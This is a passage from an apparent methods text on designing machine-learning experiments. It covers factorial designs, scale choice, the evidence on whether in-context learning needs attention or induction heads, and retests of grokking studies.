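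Further runs can separate aliased effects. Box and Hunter recommend running fractions in sequence, using each result to choose the next group of runs. The most complete follow-up is to run the other half of the design. In the running example, the first half gives W + D×H = 14.5 and the second gives W − D×H = −11.5. Half their sum is the effect of width, 1.5, and half their difference is the D×H interaction, 13.

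A single extra cell can often settle the main doubt. If width added 14.5 points and the factors didn't interact, the DH cell, which has more classes and heads but not more width, should score 75.5. If the interaction explains the 14.5 points and width does nothing, it should score 90. It scores 88, close to the second prediction. Sengupta's gate could be tested similarly by training the model with every switch on except G, though that one comparison wouldn't resolve the other aliases.

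Ho and colleagues added a ninth cell to test a promising combination that their fractional factorial design had left out, the notes with both uses of the checker. Adding up the main effects predicts a score of 0.923 for this combination. The three runs averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.018, which is compatible with the prediction.

Later runs may differ from earlier ones in software or hardware, and Babariya's unexplained shift between environments shows that such differences can matter. If the follow-up is the complete second half, a uniform shift between the two batches affects only the estimate of the three-factor interaction, because that is the contrast between the halves. If the follow-up is one extra cell, the shift is added to the measured difference between that cell and the original ones. Retraining one of the original cells alongside the new one reveals such a shift.

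### Factors with more than two levels

Two levels can show that a factor matters but can't reveal a peak, a plateau or a threshold between them. Suppose the researcher adds 400 classes to the four narrow cells of the running example:

| | 100 classes | 400 classes | 1,600 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads | 52 | 53 | 60 |
| 8 heads | 54 | 85 | 88 |

With 8 heads, increasing the number of classes to 400 gains 31 points, and increasing it further gains 3. With 4 heads, the same two steps gain 1 point and 7 points. A factor with three levels has two independent comparisons instead of one, and so does its interaction with a two-level factor. Here the interaction is large and positive in the first step and slightly negative in the second.

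Giving all three factors three levels would take 27 cells. Adding a third level only to the factor most likely to have a threshold is usually enough, and takes 12 cells here. Levels spaced by equal ratios, such as 100, 400 and 1,600, suit quantities that range over orders of magnitude.

A check that takes even less compute is to run one cell near the middle of the design, such as 400 classes, width 96 and 6 heads of dimension 16. The eight corners average 64.25. A middle score far from that would indicate that at least one factor has a curved effect, without identifying which.

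Factors can also differ in how much work each level requires. In an early large example, *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) crossed ten features of models and prompts, making 1,536 setups. This was feasible because changing a prompt requires no training. But model size (at four levels) and instruction tuning required different networks, and the study had only eight. The effect of a prompt feature is estimated from hundreds of setups, while the effect of instruction tuning is estimated from four pairs of networks, each trained once. Weber and colleagues also summarised each factor's main effect with a straight line, which could hide a peak at intermediate model sizes.

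### Ceilings, floors and the choice of scale

An interaction can come from the measuring scale instead of the network. Suppose two changes each multiply the odds of a successful run by nine, whatever the other settings:

| Starting success rate | After one change | After both | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% | 7 points | 37 points |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 40 points | 9 points |

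Measured in percentage points, the changes seem to reinforce each other in the first row and to be largely redundant in the second. On the log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), each change adds ln 9, or about 2.2, in every case, so the interaction is zero.

The D×H interaction in the running example survives this test, though it is less dramatic than 8 points against 34. At width 64, with accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0, the scores are 4 for A, 20 with more classes, 8 with more heads and 76 with both. Adding classes multiplies the odds by 6 with 4 heads and by about 36 with 8 heads.

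Ho and colleagues' data had a real ceiling. On easy tasks, the agent scored 0.910 without additions and 0.921 with both the notes and the optional checker. On harder tasks, the same two additions raised the score from 0.720 to 0.768. The raw gain was about four times as large on the hard tasks, but as a share of the distance to a perfect score, the gain was 12% on the easy tasks and 17% on the hard ones. The ceiling doesn't explain the whole difference, since the gain on hard tasks came mainly from preventing occasional invalid files that scored zero.

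The right scale for success rates depends on the question. Percentage points show how many more runs will succeed. Log-odds are better for comparing a factor's effect between conditions with very different starting rates. If a theory holds that two changes provide independent routes to success, the natural measure is the failure rate. If half the runs fail with either change alone, a quarter should fail with both. Success then rises from 0% with neither change to 50% with one and 75% with both, which looks like interference in percentage points even though the routes are independent.

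Choosing the scale before seeing the results prevents a researcher from picking whichever one makes an interaction appear or vanish. Some interactions appear on every scale that preserves the order of the scores, such as when a change helps at one level of another factor and harms at the other.

Log-odds are infinite when every run succeeds or every run fails. A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to each cell, which turns 0 of 10 into ln(0.5/10.5) = −3.0. The value then depends partly on the correction, and with only 10 runs the interval around it is wide. If most cells are at 0% or 100%, changing the scale won't recover the missing information, but making the task easier or harder, or using a continuous measure such as loss, may do so.

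### Do factorial designs cost too much?

In a factorial design, every run contributes to the estimate of every effect, so testing eight conditions can take no more runs than comparing two with the same precision. For *N* runs with a standard deviation of *s*, Box and Hunter's formula gives each main effect and interaction a standard error of 2*s*/√*N*. If the standard deviation is 6 points, 16 runs split between A and B estimate only the difference between them, with a standard error of 3 points. With two seeds in each of the eight cells, 16 runs estimate all three main effects and all four interactions, each with the same standard error.

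Changing one factor at a time takes more runs than the factorial design. It requires A and three modified versions, so matching the factorial's precision takes eight seeds each, or 32 runs, and gives no information about interactions. To detect 5-point effects reliably, the one-at-a-time design needs 92 runs under the earlier rule of 23 seeds per condition, while the factorial needs about six seeds per cell, or 48 runs.

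One weakness of this accounting is that effects within part of the design are noisier than averages over all of it. With two seeds per cell, the effect of more classes in networks with 4 heads has a standard error of 4.2 points, compared with 3 for the average over the whole design. If the interaction is large, the effect within those networks may be the one the researcher cares about.

Tuning is the more serious one, because the number of extra runs depends on the number of conditions. At 21 runs per condition, a full learning-rate sweep adds 84 runs to the one-at-a-time design and 168 to the factorial, bringing the totals to 176 and 216. The factorial still provides the interactions, but it now needs about a quarter more runs instead of fewer. Sengupta avoided the extra runs by choosing one learning rate for each optimiser, so some interactions may partly reflect learning rates that suit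 certain combinations better than others.

People have sometimes resisted factorial designs because they started with one that was too big. Box recalls in *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box* that in 1948, engineers at the chemical company ICI told him they had tried statistical experiments and they didn't work. They meant a single factorial, planned in advance to cover every factor they could think of. Running a small design first, then using its results to choose the next runs, avoids using all the available runs on factors that turn out not to matter.

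A researcher who can run only four conditions should usually cross two factors completely instead of running half of a three-factor design. At width 64, the four combinations of classes and heads score 52, 60, 54 and 88, so the D×H interaction is (34 − 8)/2 = 13 and is not aliased with any other effect. Width stays untested, but this is a known limitation that the researcher can report. In a grokking experiment, the same layout can separate the effect of an arithmetic task's modulus from that of its structure.

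## Comparing architectures: what in-context learning requires

Crossing factors works when every network has the same factors. A recurrent network has no attention heads, so nobody can match its head count to a transformer's. Switching architectures also changes the parameters per layer, the computation per token and the best learning rate all at once. The well-known claims that in-context learning (ICL) needs a transformer and that induction heads cause it both rest on comparisons of this kind.

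### The original test of recurrent networks

A transformer can look back at every token in the prompt, while a recurrent network has only a running summary of it. To test whether this matters, Chan and colleagues replaced their transformer with a plain recurrent network (RNN) or an LSTM, which adds gates that control what the summary keeps. They kept the same image encoder, loss and data, with 1,600 classes and 90% of sequences bursty. The transformer learned in context, but neither recurrent network ever performed above chance.

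The researchers describe the networks as matched on depth, hidden size and number of parameters. Their published counts show that the parameter match was loose:

| Parameters | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, whole network | 331,639 | 297,719 |
| 12 layers, whole network | 831,479 | 627,959 |
| Each layer (from the difference) | 49,984 | 33,024 |
| Everything outside the layers | 231,671 | 231,671 |

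A transformer layer has about 12 × width² parameters and an LSTM layer has about 8 × width², so at equal width and depth, the LSTM's layers have a third fewer parameters. Widening the LSTM to 79 would match the transformer's parameter count, but the two models can't have the same width, depth and parameter count at once. The difference in parameters is probably too small to explain a complete failure.

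The search for good settings is a bigger concern. Each architecture got 15 runs, with 2 or 12 layers, a peak learning rate drawn from the range 0.00001 to 0.1, and a random warm-up length. That is fewer than four runs for each factor of ten in the learning rate, split between two depths. Each setting had one run, so a failure caused by a bad setting can't be distinguished from one caused by an unlucky seed. By the earlier formula for runs of failures, 0 successes in 15 is consistent with a success rate of up to 18% among settings drawn this way.

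### Recurrent networks that did learn in context

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, repeated the image experiment with 13 architectures and 1,512 training runs. They tried three learning rates, three depths and three seeds at each of four levels of burstiness. With 90% of prompts bursty, the best run of each of these architectures gave:

| | Highest ICL accuracy | Accuracy at 100,000 steps |
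|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style transformer | 94% | 70% |
| GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 82% | 57% |
| RNN | 68% | 53% |
| LSTM | 67% | 48% |

Picking the best run inflates these scores, but not by enough to explain them. When no prompts were bursty, so that training did not reward in-context learning, the best runs scored between about 46% and 54%. All three recurrent networks peaked at 30,000 steps and were back near chance by the end, so measuring only at 100,000 steps would have missed most of the effect.

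The recurrent networks still failed on average, and Lee and colleagues attribute the successes to lucky settings. All the runs fitted their training data almost perfectly, so nearly every run that failed had memorised the data instead of learning in context. RetNet, a newer design with a recurrent form, learned in context in only 2 of 108 runs. At that rate, about three in four searches of 15 runs would find no run that learned in context.

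The two studies used nearly the same task, so the task is unlikely to explain their disagreement. Several other things changed together:

- Lee and colleagues ran more searches at moderate learning rates, with several seeds per setting.
- They added wider versions of the smaller networks to bring them to about 500,000 parameters. The RNN's width rose to 224, and the LSTM's and GRU's to 128.
- They trained for 100,000 steps instead of 500,000, with a different learning-rate schedule.
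- Their most successful recurrent network was the GRU, which Chan and colleagues did not test.

Late measurement probably doesn't fully explain the result, since Chan and colleagues report that their recurrent networks never exceeded chance. The published runs can't show which difference mattered.

Lee and colleagues also used tasks that a network can solve only by reading the prompt, which separates the ability to learn in context from the preference for it. On one of these, the key–value lookup task called associative recall, with 40 symbols and 31 pairs, the best LSTM scored 74% and the best GPT-2-style transformer 80%. Averaged over all learning rates, depths and seeds, the LSTM scored 16% and the transformer 79%. The averages alone would make the LSTM look incapable of a task on which its best run comes close to the transformer's. Both measures are needed, because the best run shows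 what an architecture can do and the average reflects how easily training gets it there.

Attention isn't necessary for reliability either, since Mamba averaged 80% on the same task. On the image task, when half of the prompts were bursty, a Llama-2-style transformer and Hyena, which uses long convolutions instead of attention, both strongly preferred ICL, while the GPT-2-style transformer did not. Lee and colleagues suspect that the two transformers differed because of their position encodings. But the transformers also have different activation functions, and the tests that changed only the position encoding did not compare these two encodings on the image task.

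### Multilayer perceptrons at equal compute

A plain MLP takes the whole prompt as one fixed-length input, without attention or a running summary. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) compares MLPs with transformers and with MLP-Mixers, which alternate between mixing information across tokens and within them.

The comparison matched the three architectures on total training compute and used the lowest-loss configuration of each. With enough compute, all three came close to the performance of ridge regression, the best possible method for the in-context regression task. All three also reached nearly zero loss on a classification task with 2,048 classes and eight labelled examples per prompt. As the number of classes or regression tasks grew, each architecture switched from memorising to learning in context.

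On regression, the MLP got rapidly worse as prompts lengthened and learned nothing from them beyond 26 examples, while the Mixer stayed near the optimum. On classification, longer prompts barely hurt the MLP's performance. A researcher who tested only one of these tasks would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about prompt length.

Every training step used new examples, so at equal compute, a network that needs less computation per example could train on more data. Tong and Pehlevan note that unlimited data favours the MLP and that transformers might outperform it when data is scarce. In their experiments, transformers began to learn in context with somewhat fewer distinct tasks or classes than MLPs did.

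The classification task in the MLP experiment was also easier to solve in context than the one Chan and colleagues used. Its inputs were eight-dimensional vectors instead of handwritten characters, and every prompt contained an example of the query's class. The original experiment, by contrast, included non-bursty sequences, which favoured memorisation. The MLP result refutes the general claim that ICL needs attention, but it doesn't show that an MLP would have succeeded on the original image task.

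The 2022 claim holds only as a difference in reliability. Transformers learn in context under a wider range of settings than older recurrent networks do, particularly when memorising is also possible. Some newer architectures without standard attention do about as well, so this advantage isn't specific to transformers.

### Induction heads and in-context learning appear together

In the transformer language models that Olsson and colleagues trained, the in-context learning score, measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training and reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion. Induction heads formed in the same window. Neither change happened in one-layer models, which can't build the two-layer circuit that induction heads usually use.

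The researchers checked that no scheduled change in the learning rate, warm-up or weight decay coincided with this window, and saw the same pattern in small models trained on different text. They listed two reasons for caution besides the possible confound of learning to combine layers. Their large models had only 15 saved checkpoints, so events that happened at different times could appear simultaneous. The ICL score was flat after the window, but the mechanism behind it could still have changed.

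To get beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. In an ordinary transformer, a token's key, which other tokens use to find it, contains no information about its neighbours in the first layer. The "smeared key" change mixes each key with the one before it:

new key of token *j* = *s* × key of token *j* + (1 − *s*) × key of token *j* − 1.

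Each head learns its own *s*, between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B … A, if *s* is small, the key of B mostly describes A. At the second A, the head can then find B by matching A against B's key, and copy B, so one layer is enough.

If induction heads drive ICL, this change should produce ICL in one-layer models and bring it forward in deeper ones. Both happened.

### Why moving two events is stronger evidence

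Two events can coincide because something else causes both. If that cause were the amount of text the model had seen, for example, changing the keys would not have moved either event. If it were learning to combine layers, one-layer models with the changed keys would still have shown no ICL, since they have only one layer. Moving the events together therefore rules out explanations of this sort that observation alone could not.

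The smeared-key experiment doesn't rule out every alternative, because the researchers changed the keys and not the induction heads themselves. Smeared keys let any head search for a token by what came before it. This could help the model recognise two-word phrases or track other local patterns, which might improve ICL without induction. The change could also make training faster overall. In either case, induction heads and ICL would still change together.

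A useful control would mix each key with the key from two tokens back. This adds the same number of parameters and blends keys in the same way, but a head that used it to find a match would attend one token too late and copy the wrong token. If ICL still appeared in one-layer models, easier induction would not explain it.

Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in ICL, and they allow that bigger models may also use other mechanisms. They consider switching off heads in small trained models their strongest evidence. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also limits the causal result to attention-only models.

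Lee and colleagues trained their 13 designs on short stories, and most showed a sudden rise in the same kind of ICL score, although most have no attention heads. The designs without attention heads may learn something equivalent to an induction head, but the sudden rise alone is not enough to infer an attention-based mechanism.

### An induction head with two adjustable numbers

Another approach is to build a model with an induction head and little else, and see how much it reproduces. In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Gautam Reddy first trained a network with two single-head attention layers followed by an MLP that outputs the label. With six seeds per experiment, the network reproduced the main effects Chan and colleagues had found, including that ICL was stronger with more classes and that ICL and memorisation coexisted when class frequencies were skewed.

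ICL accuracy rose slowly and then jumped. During the slow phase, the network learned to choose among the eight labels in the prompt instead of all 32, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. At the jump, first-layer tokens began attending to their predecessors and the query began attending to the correct label.

Reddy wanted to know whether the early attention to labels was a necessary step towards the induction head. He replaced both attention layers with three trainable numbers, which set how strongly:

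- each token attends to the one before it,
- the query attends to a label whose preceding item matches it,
- the query attends to labels in general.

This model also learned abruptly. It still did so with the third number fixed at zero, so abrupt learning doesn't require general attention to labels. The other two numbers, with the MLP, were enough to reproduce all the effects of the data.

This is strong evidence that an induction head is sufficient to explain those effects, but it can't show that one is necessary, because the reduced model has no other way to learn in context.

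The small network always ended up memorising if any of the training sequences were non-bursty, whereas the original 12-layer transformer learned in context when 10% were non-bursty. Reddy points out that ICL can't minimise the loss on such data, since some prompts don't contain the answer. The larger network may have been slower to reach the memorising solution, but the two networks also differed in depth, input type and optimiser.

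### Fixing one step during training

Singh and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the circuit delay its formation. From the start of training, their method, clamping, supplies the ideal output of one step in the circuit and lets the network learn the rest. This is the reverse of a training ablation, because it provides a part instead of removing one.

The network had two attention layers and saw two labelled images per prompt, with new labels each time. Its loss stayed for a while at ln 2, or 0.69, as it guessed between the two labels, and then fell sharply. The researchers kept one second-layer head active and clamped different steps:

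| Clamped | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | All other steps | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching the query, copying the label | A fall lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| The first layer and the matching | Copying the label | Smooth decline |
| Copying the label | The first layer, matching the query | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
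| The first layer and the copying | Matching the query | Nearly smooth decline |

The sharp fall disappeared only when a single part remained to be learned. Singh and colleagues conclude that it comes from learning the first layer, the matching and the copying together. Earlier accounts had mostly overlooked the copying.

A simple product shows why parts that each learn smoothly can produce a plateau together. Suppose the loss is ½(1 − *abc*)², where *a*, *b* and *c* measure how well each part works. The pressure on *a* to improve is

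(1 − *abc*) × *bc*.

If all three start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If *b* and *c* are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Each part therefore learns slowly until the others are useful.

More classes and more labels both delayed ICL, and clamping also showed that they slowed different parts of it. With the other parts clamped, more classes slowed only the matching, and more labels slowed only the copying. Clamping the first layer alone did not distinguish the two effects.

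These results explain when an induction head forms in a network with few alternatives, but they don't test whether in-context learning requires one. Clamping a step also gives the rest of the network a perfect input that it would never receive early in ordinary training, so the parts may interact differently when all of them are imperfect.

### How long the circuit takes to form

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved how a simplified two-layer transformer learns this kind of task. The model has 28*D*² weights, where *D* is the length of each item's vector, but if they all start at zero, they can change in only 19 independent ways. Only three of the 19 grew large in training. They correspond to attending from a label to its item, attending from the query to the matching label, and outputting that label.

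As a control, Muşat and colleagues trained the network with only those three dimensions free to change, and the induction head formed slightly sooner. The other 16 therefore don't help it to form. For this restricted case, they proved that the three always emerge in the same order and that the total time grows with the square of the prompt's length. Doubling the number of examples would make the circuit take about four times as long to form.

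This seems to contradict Aoyama and colleagues, who found that induction heads form after fewer updates when the context is longer. But their language models were trained on predictions at every token, so a longer context gave them more predictions to learn from in each update. Muşat and colleagues scored only the final query, so a longer prompt mainly adds wrong answers to choose from. The result of comparing architectures at a single prompt length and a fixed number of steps could depend heavily on which of these setups is used.

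### Initial weights and competing circuits

Starting every weight at zero simplifies the proof, but also removes the random initial advantages that can determine which circuit dominates. Singh and colleagues (2024) saw such advantages when they trained their network repeatedly from the same initial weights, with one second-layer head active in each run. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge, and the strongest, when all eight trained together.

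The other heads did not emerge in the same order in the full network as they had alone. The second to emerge had been the third slowest alone. Initial weights give some heads an advantage, but the first head to emerge then changes what is useful for the others to learn.

Competition between strategies may work similarly. Initial weights determined which circuit emerged in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, and learning speeds determined which strategy won in the experiments of Gibson and colleagues. These results suggest that a new architecture can favour ICL without being any better at it, if its initial weights favour the ICL circuit or it learns that circuit faster.

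Sharing a seed doesn't control for this, just as it doesn't for networks of different widths. The usual scale of the initial weights may also differ between architectures, and a researcher can vary that scale within each one. The relevant outcome is then the share of seeds that end with each strategy.

### What a fair comparison must report

A fair report gives the parameter count of the parts that differ, as well as the total. In the original experiment, the shared image encoder and other common parts held 70% of the two-layer transformer's parameters, which hid much of the mismatch. A fair report also gives the training compute and the number of examples seen, since architectures matched on one of these measures can differ on the others.

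For each architecture, the report needs to include the best and average scores, the settings searched, the number of runs, the success rate and the full training curves. The number of runs matters even for the best score, because more runs give more chances at a high one. On their prompt-only tasks, Lee and colleagues gave most architectures 243 runs but the six smaller ones 324. The extra runs made model sizes more equal, but they also gave the smaller architectures more attempts.

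To compare the LSTM and the transformer again, a researcher could train the transformer at width 64 and LSTMs at widths 64 and 79. With seven learning rates and three seeds for each network, that takes 63 runs. Using two versions of the task, one that allows memorising and one that requires ICL, brings the total to 126. An LSTM that succeeds only on the second version can learn in context but does not do so when it can memorise. One that fails on both may lack the ability, or the search may have missed a setting that works.

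Running fresh seeds at the most promising settings would help distinguish these. After 59 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 5%, but only for those settings. By contrast, one success that holds up on new test prompts is enough to show that an architecture can do ICL.

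## Retesting published results on grokking

Much of the early evidence on grokking came from individual training runs, and researchers have since repeated many of the experiments with more seeds and better controls. The retests confirm that grokking happens and that weight decay and the amount of training data strongly affect it. Most explanations of the delay before generalization hold only under certain conditions, and several claims about architecture, hardware and impossible tasks failed when retested.

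Power and colleagues used no weight decay for their best-known curve, but most of their other experiments used strong weight decay and three seeds per condition. For one task, near the smallest workable training set, each 1% cut in the training data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the network still learned the task, but test accuracy rose with training accuracy instead of lagging behind it.

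### Four explanations and the factor each one varied

| Explanation | Proposed cause of the delay | Factor varied |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Large weights let the network memorise, and weight decay takes time to shrink them | Size of the initial weights |
| Circuit efficiency | A memorising circuit forms first, and a generalising one that needs smaller weights slowly replaces it | Number of training examples |
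| Lazy-to-rich training | The network first fits the data with almost no change to its internal features, and learns useful ones later | A multiplier on the network's output |
| Numerical instability | Rounding errors stop the network from learning any further | The function that turns scores into probabilities |

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The second account comes from *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), which starts from the idea that memorising more examples takes a larger weight norm, while a general rule needs the same norm for any number of examples. Below a critical dataset size, memorising therefore needs a smaller norm than the general rule does. The paper confirms a surprising prediction of this account, that a network which has already grokked will stop generalising if it continues training on a dataset below the critical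 size. The test accuracy it fell to did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the account also predicted.

The numerical account comes from a 2025 study by Prieto and colleagues. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 0.00000006 to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once the correct logit exceeds the others by about 17, the other answers are too small to change the total, so the loss becomes exactly zero and the network learns nothing more from the example. Without regularisation, this can prevent grokking, and replacing softmax with a more numerically stable function restores it.

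These accounts don't exclude one another. Each study changed a different factor, so evidence that one factor matters says little about the rest.

### Holding the weight norm fixed

Grokking does not require weights to shrink. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that grokked on modular arithmetic without weight decay, even as their weight norm rose.

The norm can still affect the timing. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained MLPs to add modulo 59. Left alone, the networks generalised at almost the same norm whatever share of the data they trained on. The researchers then rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value, with 16 seeds per condition:

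| Norm, relative to its usual value at grokking | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median steps to generalise | 1,492 | 4,077 | 13,426 | 27,925 |

The networks generalised at every norm, so they don't have to cross a norm threshold, but they took much longer at higher norms. At a norm of 1.30, no run generalised within 20,000 steps. The team had used that limit in earlier work and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking.

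An eightfold increase in the learning rate shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. Rescaling the weights once, without holding their norm fixed afterwards, had little effect because training soon restored the usual norm. The weight norm also had a much weaker effect on the delay in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales activations so that the size of most weights stops mattering. These results support the weight-norm account only as a claim about how quickly grokking happens, in networks where the size of the weights affects the output.

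### Which factor matters most?

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, crossed width, training share, learning rate and weight decay on two arithmetic tasks, for 384 configurations with one seed each. Among the runs that grokked, the time to generalise was roughly proportional to

*H*^−0.27 × *D*^−2.04 × η^−0.50 × λ^−0.64,

where *H* is the width, *D* the share of the data used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Kataria concludes that data matters most, because it has the largest exponent. That ranking depends on comparing equal ratios:

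| Factor | Range tested | Speed-up from doubling it | Speed-up across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training share | 0.3–0.97 | 4.1× | 11× |
| Weight decay | 0.1–3 | 1.6× | 9× |
| Learning rate | 0.001–0.03 | 1.4× | 5.5× |
| Width | 128–512 | 1.2× | 1.5× |

Across the ranges tested, weight decay matters almost as much as data. The formula probably understates the effect of weight decay, because the fit leaves out 59 runs that did not generalise within 150,000 steps, and such failures were most common at low weight decay. Width has the smallest effect by either measure.

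### Grokking as a success rate

In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) measured how often a transformer with 11,856 parameters generalises. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed changed only the split between training and test questions and the order of the examples. A run counted as a success if its best test accuracy reached 70%. Test accuracy followed training accuracy fairly closely, so the success rate mainly measures whether the network generalises and is a poor measure of the delay between learning the training questions and generalising.

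The first factor was coverage, the share of all possible questions that are in the training set. With four digits as input, there are 10,000 possible questions. For *ab* + *cd* modulo 7, none of three runs succeeded at 5% coverage and all three did at 10%. For the same task modulo 10, 0 of 5 runs succeeded at 10% coverage, 3 of 5 at 20%, and 5 of 5 at 40%.

To find out whether the threshold depends on the number of possible answers or on the form of the calculation, Ootani crossed the two at two data budgets:

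| Training examples | Task | Modulus 8 | Modulus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | *ab* + *cd* | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 2,000 | (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 3,000 | *ab* + *cd* | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3,000 | (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With 2,000 examples, the modulus has a main effect of 65 points and the task's form has a main effect of 5. With 3,000, both effects are 5 points, so an experiment run only at 3,000 examples would have missed the effect of the modulus.

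The evidence that form hardly matters is weaker than it looks. Every run modulo 8 succeeded, so those runs couldn't show a difference, and the conclusion rests on 4 successes against 3. Changing the modulus from 8 to 10 also changes whether it divides evenly into the ten digits. Ootani attributes an exception on a smaller task to that property. There, modulus 5 failed in all ten runs and modulus 6 succeeded in all ten. With more coverage on the same task, success fell from 100% at modulus 8 to 50% at 9 and 30% at 10. Nine doesn't divide ten, so the number of possible answers probably matters as well.

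Coverage is also confounded with the number of weight updates. Ootani limited training by the number of passes through the data, so larger training sets allowed more updates. Repeating the sweep with equal updates would show how much of the threshold comes from the extra training.

Ootani then varied weight decay on addition modulo 10, with 80 of the 100 possible questions in training:

| Weight decay | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
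|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20% | 27% | 90% | 0% |
| Mean best test accuracy | 42% | 40% | 82% | 2% |

The rise from 2 to 9 successes in ten runs is unlikely to be luck (*p* ≈ 0.005 by Fisher's exact test). The failures at the two ends of the weight decay range probably have different causes. At a weight decay of 1.0, accuracy was below the 10% expected from guessing a digit, so the network had probably not learned the task at all.

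In Kataria's experiment, by contrast, nearly every network with a weight decay of 1.0 or more generalised, including those trained at Ootani's learning rate of 0.003. Kataria's networks were 8 to 80 times as large as Ootani's, started from random weights and had a different architecture, so the comparison can't show why they tolerated more decay. Weight decay has still mattered in retests, but a recommended value applies only to the kind of network it was found on.

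### The same seed on different hardware

Because of rounding, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Changing the number of CPU threads changes how a program groups its additions, and moving from a CPU to a GPU changes the grouping further.

Ootani trained the same seeds in both environments and counted the runs whose outcome flipped:

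| Comparison | Successes | Runs that flipped | 95% interval for the difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thread against 4 | 74 and 81 of 300 | 49 (21 one way, 28 the other) | −6.9 to +2.2 points |
| CPU against GPU | 86 and 85 of 100 | 19 (10 one way, 9 the other) | −7.8 to +9.8 points |

McNemar's test uses only the flipped runs. If the environment favours neither outcome, each flip is equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 21 to 28 would then happen by chance 39% of the time, and 10 to 9 is as even as 19 flips can be. Rounding therefore changed which runs succeeded but had no detectable effect on how many did. The GPU comparison can't rule out a shift of several percentage points, however.

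Some flips may be small changes in accuracy. With 80 of the 100 questions used for training, only 20 remain for the test, so one more correct answer can move a run past the 70% threshold. Other flips were large, with one seed going from 80% accuracy to 0% and another from 25% to 100%.

The flips also make pairing by seed less useful. Two unrelated sets of runs with the GPU experiment's success rates would have different outcomes in about 25% of pairs, compared with the 19% observed. The correlation between runs with the same seed is therefore only about 0.23, versus about 0.57 in the thread comparison. Comparing two training methods requires keeping the hardware and thread count fixed, and even then a tiny change to the method could flip many outcomes.

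### Three stories that did not hold up

In Ootani's own early results, changing the thread count appeared to cut success from 95% to 55%, and running on a GPU appeared to cut it from 95% to 45%. Both effects disappeared in the paired tests.

The third case was a task the network seemed unable to learn. With about 8% coverage, it failed to learn *ab* + *cd* modulo 10 in all ten runs. The same network learned the task almost perfectly at 40% coverage, and raising the weight decay also produced some successes. The mistake was to treat a result at one coverage and one weight decay as a limit of the network. Ootani calls all three cases seed confounds, but that description doesn't fit this one, because all ten seeds gave the same result.

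Splitting the task between two networks had seemed to get past that limit. Given 160 training examples in total, one network that multiplied and another that added solved the task together in all ten runs at a weight decay of 0.1, while a single network never did. The pair had two advantages: its examples covered 80% of each simple task instead of 1.6% of the full one, and its training data included the intermediate answers. To separate these, Ootani trained a single network to write out the same intermediate answers at 1.6% coverage. It also failed in all ten runs, so the intermediate answers alone were not enough. This control did not account for the pair having twice as many parameters.

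### Which architectural differences shrank

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compared a one-layer transformer with a four-layer MLP on addition modulo 97. They measured the delay between 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy, with five seeds per condition:

| Settings | MLP delay, steps | Transformer delay, steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial comparison | Not given | Not given | 2.18 |
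| Standard settings for each | 45,600 ± 5,550 | 50,800 ± 22,565 | 1.11 |
| Best weight decay found for each | 26,800 ± 6,419 | 50,800 ± 38,745 | 1.90 |

The gap nearly vanished with better settings, then returned with further tuning. Manir and Rupa attribute its return to the transformer's poor weight decay in the middle row. Their figures suggest another cause, because the MLP's average delay fell by 41% while the transformer's did not change. With the transformer's "best" weight decay, the delay averaged 24,000 steps over the three seeds used to select it but 50,800 over five, so luck probably influenced the choice.

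The final difference of 24,000 steps has a standard error of about 17,600, so even its direction is uncertain. Although the paper describes the settings as matched, the MLP used SGD and the transformer AdamW throughout. The claim that transformers grok much more slowly has therefore lost most of its support, but these experiments don't show that the two architectures grok at the same speed.

The study's results on activation functions, the nonlinear functions that MLP units apply, depended even more on the settings. These are results for the same four-layer design:

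| Activation | Learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.002, width 256 | Learning rate 0.03, weight decay 0.0005, width 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 succeeded | 5 of 5, mean delay 45,600 |
| ReLU | 2 of 5, mean delay 266,000 | 5 of 5, mean delay 196,800 |
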